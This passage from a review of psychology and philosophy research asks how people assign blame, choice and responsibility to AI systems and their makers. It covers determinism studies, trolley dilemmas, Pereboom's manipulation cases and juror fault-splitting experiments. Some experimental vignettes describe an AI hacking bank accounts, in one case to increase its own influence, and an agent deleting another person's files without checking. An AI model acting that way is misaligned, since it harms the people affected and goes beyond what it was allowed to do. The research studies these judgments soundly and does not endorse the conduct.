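This is very nearly the difference between a deterministic and a stochastic policy, such as the greedy and sampling versions of the clinic's agent.

In the first experiment, 151 people rated from 1 to 7 their agreement that the machine probably has a conscious mental life, meaning that it consciously sees colours, feels emotions and makes decisions. The average was 2.5 for the deterministic machine and 4.2 for the indeterministic one. The mention of decisions might have caused this difference, so Björnsson and Shepherd removed it and asked 79 more people. The averages were then 2.7 and 4.0, so people apparently think a machine is less likely to see colours or feel emotions if it would repeat itself exactly.

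Other participants in the first experiment read about how predictable and controllable the machine was. In one version, the scientists who built it can usually predict exactly what it will do and often arrange situations to make it do what they want. In the other, the scientists understand its mechanisms in detail but can do neither. Which version participants read made no reliable difference to how conscious the machine seemed to them.

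A third experiment, with 300 people, used similar stories and added questions about choice, free will and responsibility.

| Agreement (1 to 7) | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| Its beliefs and desires explain what it does | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
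| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| It is morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| Factors outside its control ultimately explain its behaviour | 5.51 | 4.54 | 5.01 | 4.36 |

Determinism lowered every rating except the last, which it raised, and the biggest drop was in deliberation and choice. The indeterministic machine's free will rating was also below the midpoint of 4, so people doubted that either machine was free, and determinism strengthened that doubt.

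Scientists' control over the machine reliably changed only three judgments, those about choice, free will and outside factors. People saw less choice in the controllable machine but held it about as responsible as the uncontrollable one. A cue that lowers perceived choice therefore won't necessarily lower perceived responsibility by a similar amount, and researchers studying blame have to ask about it directly.

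Björnsson and Shepherd's participants were less willing to explain the machine's behaviour by its beliefs and desires when it was deterministic. This looks like the bypassing that people read into stories about humans, and it is surprising because Rose and Nichols's participants saw no bypassing in computers. Björnsson and Shepherd's participants may have treated a machine that acts like a person as they would treat a person. If so, telling people that a system is deterministic could lower their view of a talking AI system more than their view of a spreadsheet.

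The stories used the word "deterministically", which may have influenced participants even though a definition followed. Nahmias and colleagues kept this kind of word out of their supercomputer story because it can suggest an answer to participants. This influence is a less convincing explanation of why people also doubted that the machine sees colours.

The phrase "the exact same way each time" may also have made the machine sound simple, a possibility Björnsson and Shepherd consider. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a deterministic machine that visibly adapts, such as an agent that deletes a folder on Monday but, because of a note, leaves a nearly identical one alone on Tuesday.

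It is also unclear how determinism affected judgments about consciousness. Björnsson and Shepherd compared statistical models of their data and found modest support for an indirect route, in which determinism first makes the machine seem less capable of things like free choice and moral knowledge. They concede that participants' answers may all have reflected one general impression of agency. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall found an influence in the other direction, with robots seeming slightly freer to participants when described as conscious. A person who hears that an AI system was trained may therefore revise several beliefs about it at once.

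### Mentioning the engineers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) introduced named makers who decided what a particular machine should do in a particular situation. None of the machines discussed so far had such makers. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 American adults a story about a train in a mine that has lost its brakes and steering. If nobody intervenes, it will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Diverting it onto a side rail will save them but kill a miner standing there.

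Each participant read one of four versions of the story, with about 250 people per version. In the first, a repairman is at the switch, and in the second, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". In the third, the company's engineers have programmed the robot. The fourth uses the same story as the third, but participants are asked what the engineers may program the robot to do.

| Whose conduct participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it, or program the robot to |
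|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much as they judged the repairman when the story did not mention engineers. When it did, the share of participants who found the sacrifice permissible was about nine percentage points lower, and the share who said the robot should go through with it was about ten points lower. Mentioning the engineers added no information about the robot's abilities or the number of people at risk. This pattern did not detectably vary with how much participants knew about AI, how often they used it or whether they had training in it.

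Chen and Xie asked what the robot may and should do, not how much blame it deserves afterwards, so this isn't evidence that "programmed" makes people blame a robot more. Someone who thinks that a programmed robot mustn't divert the train might blame the robot if it does, or might equally blame the engineers and excuse the robot for following its program. Even the answers to the two questions that participants were asked sometimes differed, since 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

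Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop. The first is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. A repairman decides once, under pressure, about these five people, whereas an engineer decides in advance that the robot will sacrifice one person whenever that would save five. The second is that participants object to letting a robot decide who lives, more than to what the robot would do.

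Participants' written reasons give some support to the second explanation. Among those who judged the plain robot, 7.6 per cent mainly objected that a robot shouldn't make life-or-death decisions at all, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who judged the programmed one. The objection appeared in only 5.6 per cent of answers about the engineers. Participants who judged the engineers were also the least likely to say that the sacrifice should go ahead, so delegation can't easily explain their reluctance. Chen and Xie used a language model to help sort the answers, and they treat the analysis as exploratory.

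The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people react to the word "trained". If people dislike standing rules that somebody adopted on purpose, "trained" should bother them less than "programmed", since the engineers may never have considered a runaway train. If people dislike delegation, the two words should bother them equally, because the machine makes the decision either way. In their story, Chen and Xie don't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or let the robot learn from data. They suggest that people may judge explicit rules more strictly because such rules seem more deliberate, but they call this an open question.

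Chen and Xie's result seems to conflict with one of Nahmias, Allen and Loveall's explanations. If everybody already assumes that robots run on a program, mentioning the program should not change their judgments. But the students read only that the robots were preprogrammed, while Chen and Xie's participants read about a company's engineers. Perhaps being reminded of the engineers changes people's judgments, rather than learning how the machine works. This is only a guess, because the two teams also asked different questions.

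### Near misses

No published experiment seems to ask about blame or choice using stories that differ only in whether a machine was "trained to" or "programmed to" do something, though some come fairly close.

The nearest comparison between learned behaviour and fixed rules comes from marketing. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers forgive a company more readily for an algorithm's mistake than for a person's. In one experiment, an electronics company apologises for a charity campaign that blamed Covid-19 on a "Chinese virus". Participants were earning 150 cents and could donate some of it to the charity through the company. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

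Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm used machine learning. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi had predicted this, arguing that an algorithm that modifies itself without human help seems more human, so people see more agency in it and hold it more responsible for the harm.

This fits the idea that learning makes a machine seem more like an agent, but the research mainly measured how people responded to the company. Consumers who don't blame the software at all might still judge the company more harshly because they think it reckless to rely on software that rewrites itself. The research also predates today's AI agents, and Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's examples of machine learning are mostly recommendation systems like those of Netflix and Spotify.

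Other experiments vary how much the wording presents a system as an agent. In Petersen and Almor's (2025) *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about Dr. A.I., a language model whose cure for the common cold puts several people in hospital and kills one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried to" give accurate advice and "made an error". In the other, it "was designed to" give accurate advice, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it.

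On a scale from 1 to 100, the students' ratings of the AI's responsibility averaged 49.9 after the first version and 49.1 after the second. Only students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when it "tried to" help. This interaction was only just statistically significant, and nearly all the students had little experience, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100.

Petersen and Almor also conclude that the "tried to" wording led people to hold the company less responsible. But the company's raw average responsibility score was slightly higher for "tried to" (72) than for "was designed to" (69), so this conclusion is shaky.

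In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by contrast, participants assigned more responsibility to an AI system that makes art when the story presented it as an artist than when the story presented it as an artist's tool. But the artist version described the system in openly human terms, which "trained to" and "designed to" do not.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the system most like the clinic's agent. An AI system hacks into bank accounts to make money for its user. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' blame of the system averaged 47 when the user had ordered the hacking and 74 when the user had asked only for money and the system chose the method. Who chose the harmful method evidently affects how much people blame the system. Training makes it harder to say who chose, because nobody tells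 the clinic's agent to delete the folder, but its makers gave it the tendency to do so. None of Carro and Lagnado's stories mention the system's training.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on "trained to" would have to separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of what it implies, mainly about the makers' intention. "Programmed to" suggests more strongly than "trained to" that the makers intended what the agent did. If people blamed the trained agent more, they might see more choice in it, or they might only think its makers were less at fault. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment should state the makers' intention in every version and vary it independently of the wording.

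| | The engineers wanted this | The engineers didn't want this |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | They wrote a rule that makes the agent delete old folders when the disk is full. | They wrote a rule for freeing disk space. Because of a mistake in the rule, the agent deletes old folders. |
| Trained | They trained the agent on examples until it deleted old folders when the disk was full. | They trained the agent to free disk space. Along the way, it acquired a tendency to delete old folders. |

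Every version should mention the engineers equally often, given what happened when Chen and Xie introduced them. Every version should also say that the agent would have asked first if the folder had carried a note. Otherwise, participants may assume that the programmed agent is rigid and the trained one adaptable, and the experiment would then test the effect of perceived flexibility.

"Trained" can also imply competence, as in "a trained nurse", so people may expect more of a trained agent and judge it more harshly when it fails. Asking participants how competent the agent seems could help show whether this happens. So could adding a version in which the agent "learned to" delete old folders, which sounds less like a professional qualification. The stories should avoid the engineers' term "reward", because a reader could take it to mean that the agent enjoys something, and Nahmias, Allen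 and Loveall's results suggest that apparent feelings affect free will ratings.

Some participants should rate whether the agent made a choice and others whether it had a choice, so that answering one question doesn't influence answers to the other. All participants should rate blame for the agent, the engineers and the clinic on separate scales instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame among them.

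The experiment would also have to be large. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between "programmed" and "trained", the researchers would need nearly 800 people. To detect whether the makers' intention changes that difference by 0.2, they would need more than 3,100. They should decide beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter. If they then found no effect of the word, they could conclude that it makes no important difference. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall's studies were too small to support that conclusion about learning.

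## Blame when someone else designed or instructed the agent

The phrase "it was trained to" implies a trainer. A listener may excuse the agent because of what the trainer wanted or because of what the trainer did to it. Most of the evidence on which of these matters comes from experiments that used stories about people and were done several years before ChatGPT.

People generally condemn someone less for a bad outcome if she had to act as she did, and her intentions don't fully explain this. Martin and Cushman (2016) compared someone who chooses to do the right thing and accidentally causes harm with someone who has no choice but to do it and causes the same harm. Participants punished the one who chose freely relatively more, although her intentions were, if anything, better. Coercion apparently makes the harm seem less like the agent's own doing.

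### Pereboom's four cases

Some incompatibilists use cases of manipulation to argue that determinism rules out responsibility. Derk Pereboom's 2001 version, the best known, describes several cases in which a man called Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. The cases differ only in the origin of Plum's thinking. In each one, he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He wants to commit the murder, it fits his character, and he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to.

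1. Neuroscientists act directly on Plum's brain to produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder. He doesn't seem responsible.
2. Neuroscientists instead programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly. They did their work earlier, but that can't make him responsible.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist. The training had the same effect as the programming, so he still isn't responsible.
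4. Plum had a normal childhood in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature led him to the same reasoning and the same murder. If there is no relevant difference between this and the training, he isn't responsible here either.
5. This last Plum is like everybody else in a deterministic universe. If determinism is true, nobody is responsible, and compatibilism is false.

Compatibilists can reply in two ways. In his "hard-line" reply, Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but reasons from the ordinary case to the manipulated one. If Plum is responsible after a normal childhood, as compatibilists believe, then he is also responsible when neuroscientists produce his reasoning, however odd that sounds.

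Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. An obvious candidate is that neuroscientists have intentions and the distant past doesn't. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw describe the argument against this. If an agent's surroundings drive him to murder, he faces the same situation whether somebody arranged those surroundings or they came about by accident, so it is hard to see why another person's wishes should affect his responsibility.

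Ordinary people do seem to think the cases differ. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports that Adam Feltz tested all four in 2013 and found different ratings of free will, responsibility and blame for each. He also found that people excused someone less when a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than when a person had. This suggests that a manipulator's intentions matter to people, but it doesn't refute Pereboom, who could say that people are inconsistent.

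### What the manipulator wanted

Phillips and Shaw tested this with a story set in the 1950s. A government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, and hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the shortage to provoke the raid and start a war, while in the other it does so by mistake. The workers know nothing about any plan, and their hunger and actions are the same in both versions.

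Seventy-eight people each read one version. Agreement that the workers deserved blame averaged 5.3 when the shortage was an accident and 4.4 when the government had planned the raid, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d of 0.62).

A second experiment, with 334 people, included the plot in both versions and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers' average blame rating was 3.9 when they raided the village the government had in mind and 4.3 when they raided a different one. Participants blamed the government equally in both versions, so they hadn't simply shifted blame from the workers to the government.

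The comparison is flawed, though, because the workers had heard on the news that the intended village had spare food, and the story gives them no such reason to attack the other one. Killing people in a village that may have nothing to eat is harder to excuse, whatever the government was planning.

Phillips and Shaw think a plan makes people see the manipulator as controlling the agent from a distance. Later experiments used four different stories. In the last experiment, people agreed more that the manipulator "made" the agent act when the manipulator had intended the act (5.3) than when it was an accident (3.5). In a mediation analysis, this judgment accounted for part of the drop in blame, whereas in earlier experiments the judgment that the manipulator had behaved badly did not.

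Participants also didn't think that the situation, such as the lack of food, had pushed the workers any harder when somebody had planned it, so they weren't simply imagining a worse famine. But a wish to excuse the workers could still have led participants to judge that the government made them do it.

### What the manipulator did

Murray and Lombrozo tested the components of manipulation one at a time in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee on a table below. A businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man named Cedric falls, hits his head and dies.

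In the most manipulative version, the tourist wants Cedric dead and drops a pill that makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. In the least manipulative version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut, and the businessman would rather kill Cedric than let the hot coffee scald him. Across all six stories, the person in the businessman's position received an average blame rating of 3.4 out of 7 in the most manipulative version and about 5.6 in the least.

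How responsible he seemed didn't reliably depend on whether a person or something else set off the events, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether they foresaw his reaction. Three other factors did make a difference. The table gives the ratings for versions in which he means to kill, before and after the researchers added each factor.

| What the researchers added | His blame (1 to 7) | His free will (1 to 7) |
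|---|---|---|
| The tourist intends to make him jump up | 5.72 → 5.31 | 5.81 → 5.34 |
| The tourist also intends Cedric's death | 5.23 → 4.68 | 5.43 → 4.72 |
| The tourist also uses the drug, not just a nut | 5.30 → 3.61 | 5.23 → 2.78 |

The tourist's intentions lower blame by about half a point each time, but only the drug lowers it below the midpoint of 4.

The half-point drops may not be specific to manipulation. When the businessman wanted Cedric dead, people also held the tourist less responsible, although the businessman acts later and can't have influenced the tourist. Two people who want the same outcome seem to share some of the responsibility for it. Phillips and Shaw's workers may have been held less responsible for a similar reason, since nobody in that research checked for an effect in the opposite direction. But the drug had a much larger effect on the businessman's responsibility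 than his state of mind had on the tourist's.

Murray and Lombrozo say the drug bypasses the businessman's normal way of forming desires. This is milder than the bypassing that Murray and Nahmias think people read into determinism, because the drugged businessman's desire still produces his action. The drug skips only the thinking that might have led him to want Cedric dead, or to decide against it.

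They use the results against Pereboom. People excuse someone when a manipulator bypasses his normal thinking, but ordinary causes in a deterministic universe don't bypass it, so the two cases differ in a relevant way. If the manipulator leaves his thinking alone, people don't excuse him in the first place. Either way, a step of the argument fails. Pereboom can reply that his argument is about whether Plum is responsible, not about how many people think so. But he relies on readers' sense that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and the experiments suggest that this sense comes from the bypassing, which is absent from the last case.

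Murray and Lombrozo describe an earlier experiment in which Chandra Sripada (2012) found that people saw a man as less free and less responsible for killing a woman if an evil scientist had manipulated him into it than if the scientist had planned the manipulation but never carried it out. Sripada suggests this was because the scientist had distorted the information available to the man, and because the killing didn't reflect who he truly was.

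None of this research shows that an ordinary upbringing excuses people in the same way. In Nahmias and colleagues' story about twins, most students blamed Fred for keeping the wallet even though the selfish Jerksons had raised him. The Jerksons never planned for Fred to find a wallet, and they presumably shaped his thinking over many years instead of cutting it short. Parents who raised a child to commit a particular murder would be much more like the tourist.

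Training an AI system resembles upbringing in that the company that trained the clinic's agent never had this folder in mind, just as the Jerksons never had the wallet in mind. It also resembles the drug, because training by reward changes what an agent tends to do without giving it reasons. If people judge machines as they judge humans, they would blame the agent somewhat less if the company had set out to destroy patients' records, but hardly any less if the company had only wanted a tidy disk.

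### An AI that hacks a bank

In most of Carro and Lagnado's stories about a hacking AI, a system used by millions of people breaks into hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

The main experiment had three versions, each read by just over 50 people. In the two already mentioned, Henry either orders the AI to infiltrate accounts at the bank or asks it only to "generate money quickly". In the third, he gives no order and just mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, so it hacks the bank.

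| What happens | AI's blame | Henry's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI hacks for its own goal | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Ratings of how much each party had caused the losses and could have foreseen them followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to how autonomous the AI seems. An AI that carries out an order seems like a tool under somebody's control, so people focus on the person who gave the order.

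But the version with the order differs from the others in two ways. Henry specifies the method, which leaves the AI less to decide, and he orders a crime. The story calls him "a malicious user". Participants may have blamed the AI less because there was an obvious criminal to blame instead.

The third version helps to separate these explanations. An AI with its own goal has more autonomy than one trying to fulfil a request, but Henry didn't order a crime in either case. If more autonomy always meant more blame, the AI's rating should have risen, and it didn't. With so few people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of 10 points, but the averages show no sign of one. People may care about who decided to break the law, and any further freedom the AI has may make little difference.

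A better test would have Henry order a theft but leave the AI to choose the victim and the method. The AI's blame should then be well above 47 if autonomy explains the results, but stay low if Henry's crime explains them.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a rogue AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking.

| Who does what | Blame for the one who instructs | Blame for the one who hacks |
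|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders Henry to hack | 57 | 87 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

Receiving an order lowered the AI's blame by 26 points but Henry's by only 7. This supports the autonomy explanation, because people presumably think Henry could have refused. But it isn't decisive, because participants blamed the AI much less for giving the order than they blamed Henry for giving the same one. Henry's blame may have dropped less because participants placed less blame on the AI that ordered him.

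The swapped stories are also rather strange, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign and Henry goes along with it. Carro and Lagnado recruited the readers of these stories separately, and they were about seven years older on average than the original readers, so some of the difference in ratings could come from who took part.

### Adding a developer

The experiment most relevant to "it was trained to" includes the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the company has found in safety tests that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Henry only asks for money, the company has failed to test the AI properly.

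| | Henry's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the developer more than anyone else, even though the developer took no part in the hacking and didn't want it. Henry's blame was 36.4, down from 49.7 in the same story without a developer. The AI's blame, which was 73.7 without the developer, didn't change reliably. When Henry ordered the crime, adding the developer made no reliable difference to his blame or the AI's.

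Henry's lower rating is surprising because he behaves worse in the longer story. He leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, even though the developer expects users to watch it. His rating fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, but Carro and Lagnado's test found no reliable difference between the two changes, so we can't conclude that the developer's presence lowered Henry's rating more than the AI's.

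The result fits the prediction from the research on people. This developer is reckless but never intends the AI to rob a bank, and when one person carelessly sets off another's crime, that does little to reduce the criminal's blame. The manipulation experiments predict a real drop in the AI's blame when a developer builds it in order to steal, but none of Carro and Lagnado's stories has such a developer. The stories also mention testing and release but not training, so participants had no particular reason to think the AI's tendencies came from the developer.

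In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which works out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Henry only asked for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame, the language model 70 and Henry 28. When he ordered the hacking, they gave Henry 93 and the tool and the model a little under 50 each.

It seems odd to blame the tool more than the model that planned the crime. In the clinic's agent, the equivalent would be the software that runs a delete command after the language model writes it. Participants may have cared about which part was closest to the harm, as people often do when one human instigates a crime and another carries it out. The story's wording may also have led them to blame the tool more, because it describes the tool as acting "autonomously" and the model as translating Henry's request into steps.

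Henry's blame was 21 points lower than when the AI was a single system, although he did the same thing. A company could therefore change how much people blame the customer by describing its product as several cooperating components, without changing how the product works.

### When one party's blame lowers another's

People often treat blame as if it were limited, even though in most of these experiments they could have given everyone 100. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people across three studies about driving, medical and military cases in which a human and a machine acted independently and harm followed. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other, again regardless of which was the machine.

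That pattern strengthens the suspicion that Henry's order lowered the AI's blame partly by making Henry a criminal. But by that reasoning, a reckless developer should also have lowered the AI's blame somewhat, and any such effect was too small to detect. Carro and Lagnado suggest that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. Their last experiment doesn't fit this well, because splitting the AI in two lowered Henry's blame without adding a human.

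A simpler possible explanation is that people reduced blame where they were least sure of it. Henry had asked a vague question and done nothing obviously wrong, so people may have found it easiest to blame him less once they could blame someone else. The AI had broken into a bank, whatever was true of its developer. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by making the user's fault clear and the AI's doubtful.

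Phillips and Shaw's results are another exception, because people's judgments of how badly the government had behaved didn't explain why they blamed the workers less. In Phillips and Shaw's stories, one party creates the situation in which the other acts, whereas the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' work act independently. An AI system's trainer is more like the government than like a driver who shares the road.

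### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't order a chatbot to pay damages, so when people blame one, either someone else pays or no one does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay compensation.

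Jurors might be more receptive to that kind of argument. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional lawsuits over harm involving generative AI. The participants all had university degrees and first learned a simplified legal test for fault, so their answers aren't purely folk judgments. Each participant judged two of four cases and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

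One case resembles that of the clinic's folder. Two business owners share a server, and one asks an AI system to fix his slow website without mentioning that the server also holds the other owner's data. The AI finds the disk full, makes a wrong assumption about which old data matter, and deletes the other owner's files. Participants assigned the AI some of the fault in 37 per cent of their verdicts on this case. Across all four cases, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI at least once.

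Some participants explicitly considered who had shaped the system. One gave the AI only 20 per cent of the fault for repeating a confidential manuscript, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Another gave the AI 65 per cent for deleting the files without checking with anyone, and gave the company nothing because it wasn't directly involved. Participants who saw more agency in the AI systems they use themselves were hardly more inclined to blame the AI (a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be due to chance).

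Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to redistribute the fault among the other three parties. Three participants who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript revised them in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
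| One moves the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increases every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One increases only the victim's and user's shares | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Many American courts deduct the victim's share of the fault from the damages, so the last revision would reduce the amount owed to the victim on a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

How often the AI's share of the blame "leaks" to the victim or the user depends on where we think that share should go. If all of it should go to the company, some leaked in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If it should be spread in proportion to the other shares, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift fault towards the victim or the user, because it excludes participants who merely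 rescaled their answers without changing their minds about how the humans compare.

Even that figure may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, and people often change their answers a little when they answer the same question twice. In two of the four cases, participants also read that the company had not contributed to the harm, so they had good reason not to give it the AI's share. But most of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the other two cases, in which the company was partly at fault.

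The law could assign liability without relying on jurors' instincts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an employer is usually liable for an employee's share of the fault, however freely the employee acted, and that courts could treat an AI system's share the same way. A company would then gain nothing by telling a jury that its system acted by its own choice. Alternatively, courts could treat the system as a product. The European Union will do so for AI products released from 9 December 2026, and victims will not have to prove negligence.

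## Why people blame machines they describe as having no choice

Many people say that a machine that has done harm only followed its programming. Yet when researchers ask how much blame it deserves, the average answer is well above zero. A clinic worker might insist that an AI agent had no choice about deleting a folder and still rate its blame at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. If only things that can choose deserve blame, one of those answers is wrong.

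Most of the research on this appeared between 2021 and early 2023, before AI agents were in common use. Participants read about robots, hiring software and hospital systems.

### Two answers from the same people

Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took real reports of AI systems acting immorally and wrote nearly identical stories about humans. In two studies, participants judged the humans' conduct as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AI systems'. In their written explanations, they more often denied that the AI systems had any agency, and said the systems were programmed and so did not intend what they did.

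People talk about chatbots in a similar way. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about large language models and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI misbehaves. Asked how such systems can be bad, 17 of them pointed to the people who use them. One interviewee complained that an AI was "looking out for its best interests" and then concluded that "it's a problem with the programmer". (Banks writes that Wilson and colleagues found more blame for AI systems than for humans, but they found the reverse.)

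*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) compares people's explanations with their own blame ratings, which neither of those studies does. It reports three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classifies Taylor's symptoms as non-urgent, and after an eight-hour wait Taylor either gets some medication or dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (the company or hospital) deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They explained each rating in a sentence or two. One wrote that "the system was just acting based on how it was programmed".

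| Experiment | Mentioned the developer or user when explaining the AI's blame | Their blame for the AI | Everyone else's blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 44% | 2.56 | 3.41 |
| Hospital | 37% | 2.71 | 3.88 |
| Hospital, more varied stories | 41% | 2.53 | 3.54 |

People who mentioned the developer or user blamed the AI about a point less than others did, but still gave it more than 2.5 on average. The published averages and standard deviations would be arithmetically impossible if more than about 42 per cent of these people had answered 0, so in each experiment most of them gave the AI some blame.

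But people can mention a developer without denying that the machine had a choice. Lima and colleagues identified these explanations by searching for fragments such as "progr", "company" and "doct", so the search would also have matched an answer saying that a doctor should have checked on Taylor.

### How much blame, and how much punishment

Some studies find that people blame machines about as much as humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies in which a total of 394 people read about real defendants in Florida who were seeking bail. In one study, an AI program or a human adviser advised the judge, and in the other, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, such as having the authority to do something or owing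 compensation. Their blame for humans and AI programs didn't reliably differ. But they were less willing to assign blame and liability than the other kinds of responsibility, to humans as well as to AI, so the similar ratings don't mean that they condemned the AI harshly.

People also say they want to punish machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 3,315 people in the United States about an AI program, a robot or a human that commits an offence in medicine or war. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 3.

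| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for what happened | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On average, people wanted a moderate punishment for machines they thought were barely aware of their actions, but opinions varied widely. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with the 1.12 expected if equal numbers had chosen each of the four points, and the researchers note that many participants wanted no punishment.

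Not every study finds that people blame machines. The 2023 paper cites research by Lee and colleagues in which participants did not blame robots for their actions in a trolley dilemma, where someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In a more recent experiment by Carro and Lagnado, however, participants gave some blame to an AI system that hacked a bank on a user's orders, although this experiment doesn't repeat any of the older ones.

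### Blame as another word for cause

People who blame the machine may only mean that it caused the harm, just as we blame the weather for a late train without thinking the weather had a choice. If so, blame should depend on how much of the harm people think the machine caused, not on what they think it knew.

The bail studies give this some support, since blame followed cause rather than authority or skill. Participants' ratings of cause, blame, praise and liability tended to rise and fall together, as did their ratings of authority, skill, task and obligation. They thought AI programs had much less authority than humans (a gap of 0.75 to 0.89 points) and fewer of the necessary skills (0.65 to 0.80), but caused the outcome to about the same degree.

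Praise doesn't fit so well. If blame merely records what caused a bad outcome, praise should record what caused a good one. Yet participants praised human judges more than AI programs that made the same kind of decision, by 0.46 points, even though they saw both as about equally causal. (When the human or AI only gave advice, praise didn't reliably differ.)

Stuart and Kneer (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does.

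What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. He causes the pollution in every version, so people who use "blame" to mean "cause" would have ignored his knowledge. Knowledge accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in blame left over by the other factors, while the kind of agent accounted for 4 per cent. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee in most versions, but the effect of knowledge did not reliably differ between kinds of agent.

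### Knowledge without choice

These results make more sense if people think a machine can know it is doing harm without being free to do anything else. A chess program might "know" that a move loses its queen and still have to play it. If people see machines this way, they should say that a harmful machine knew what it was doing, and blame it more when it knew, whether or not they think it was free to act differently.

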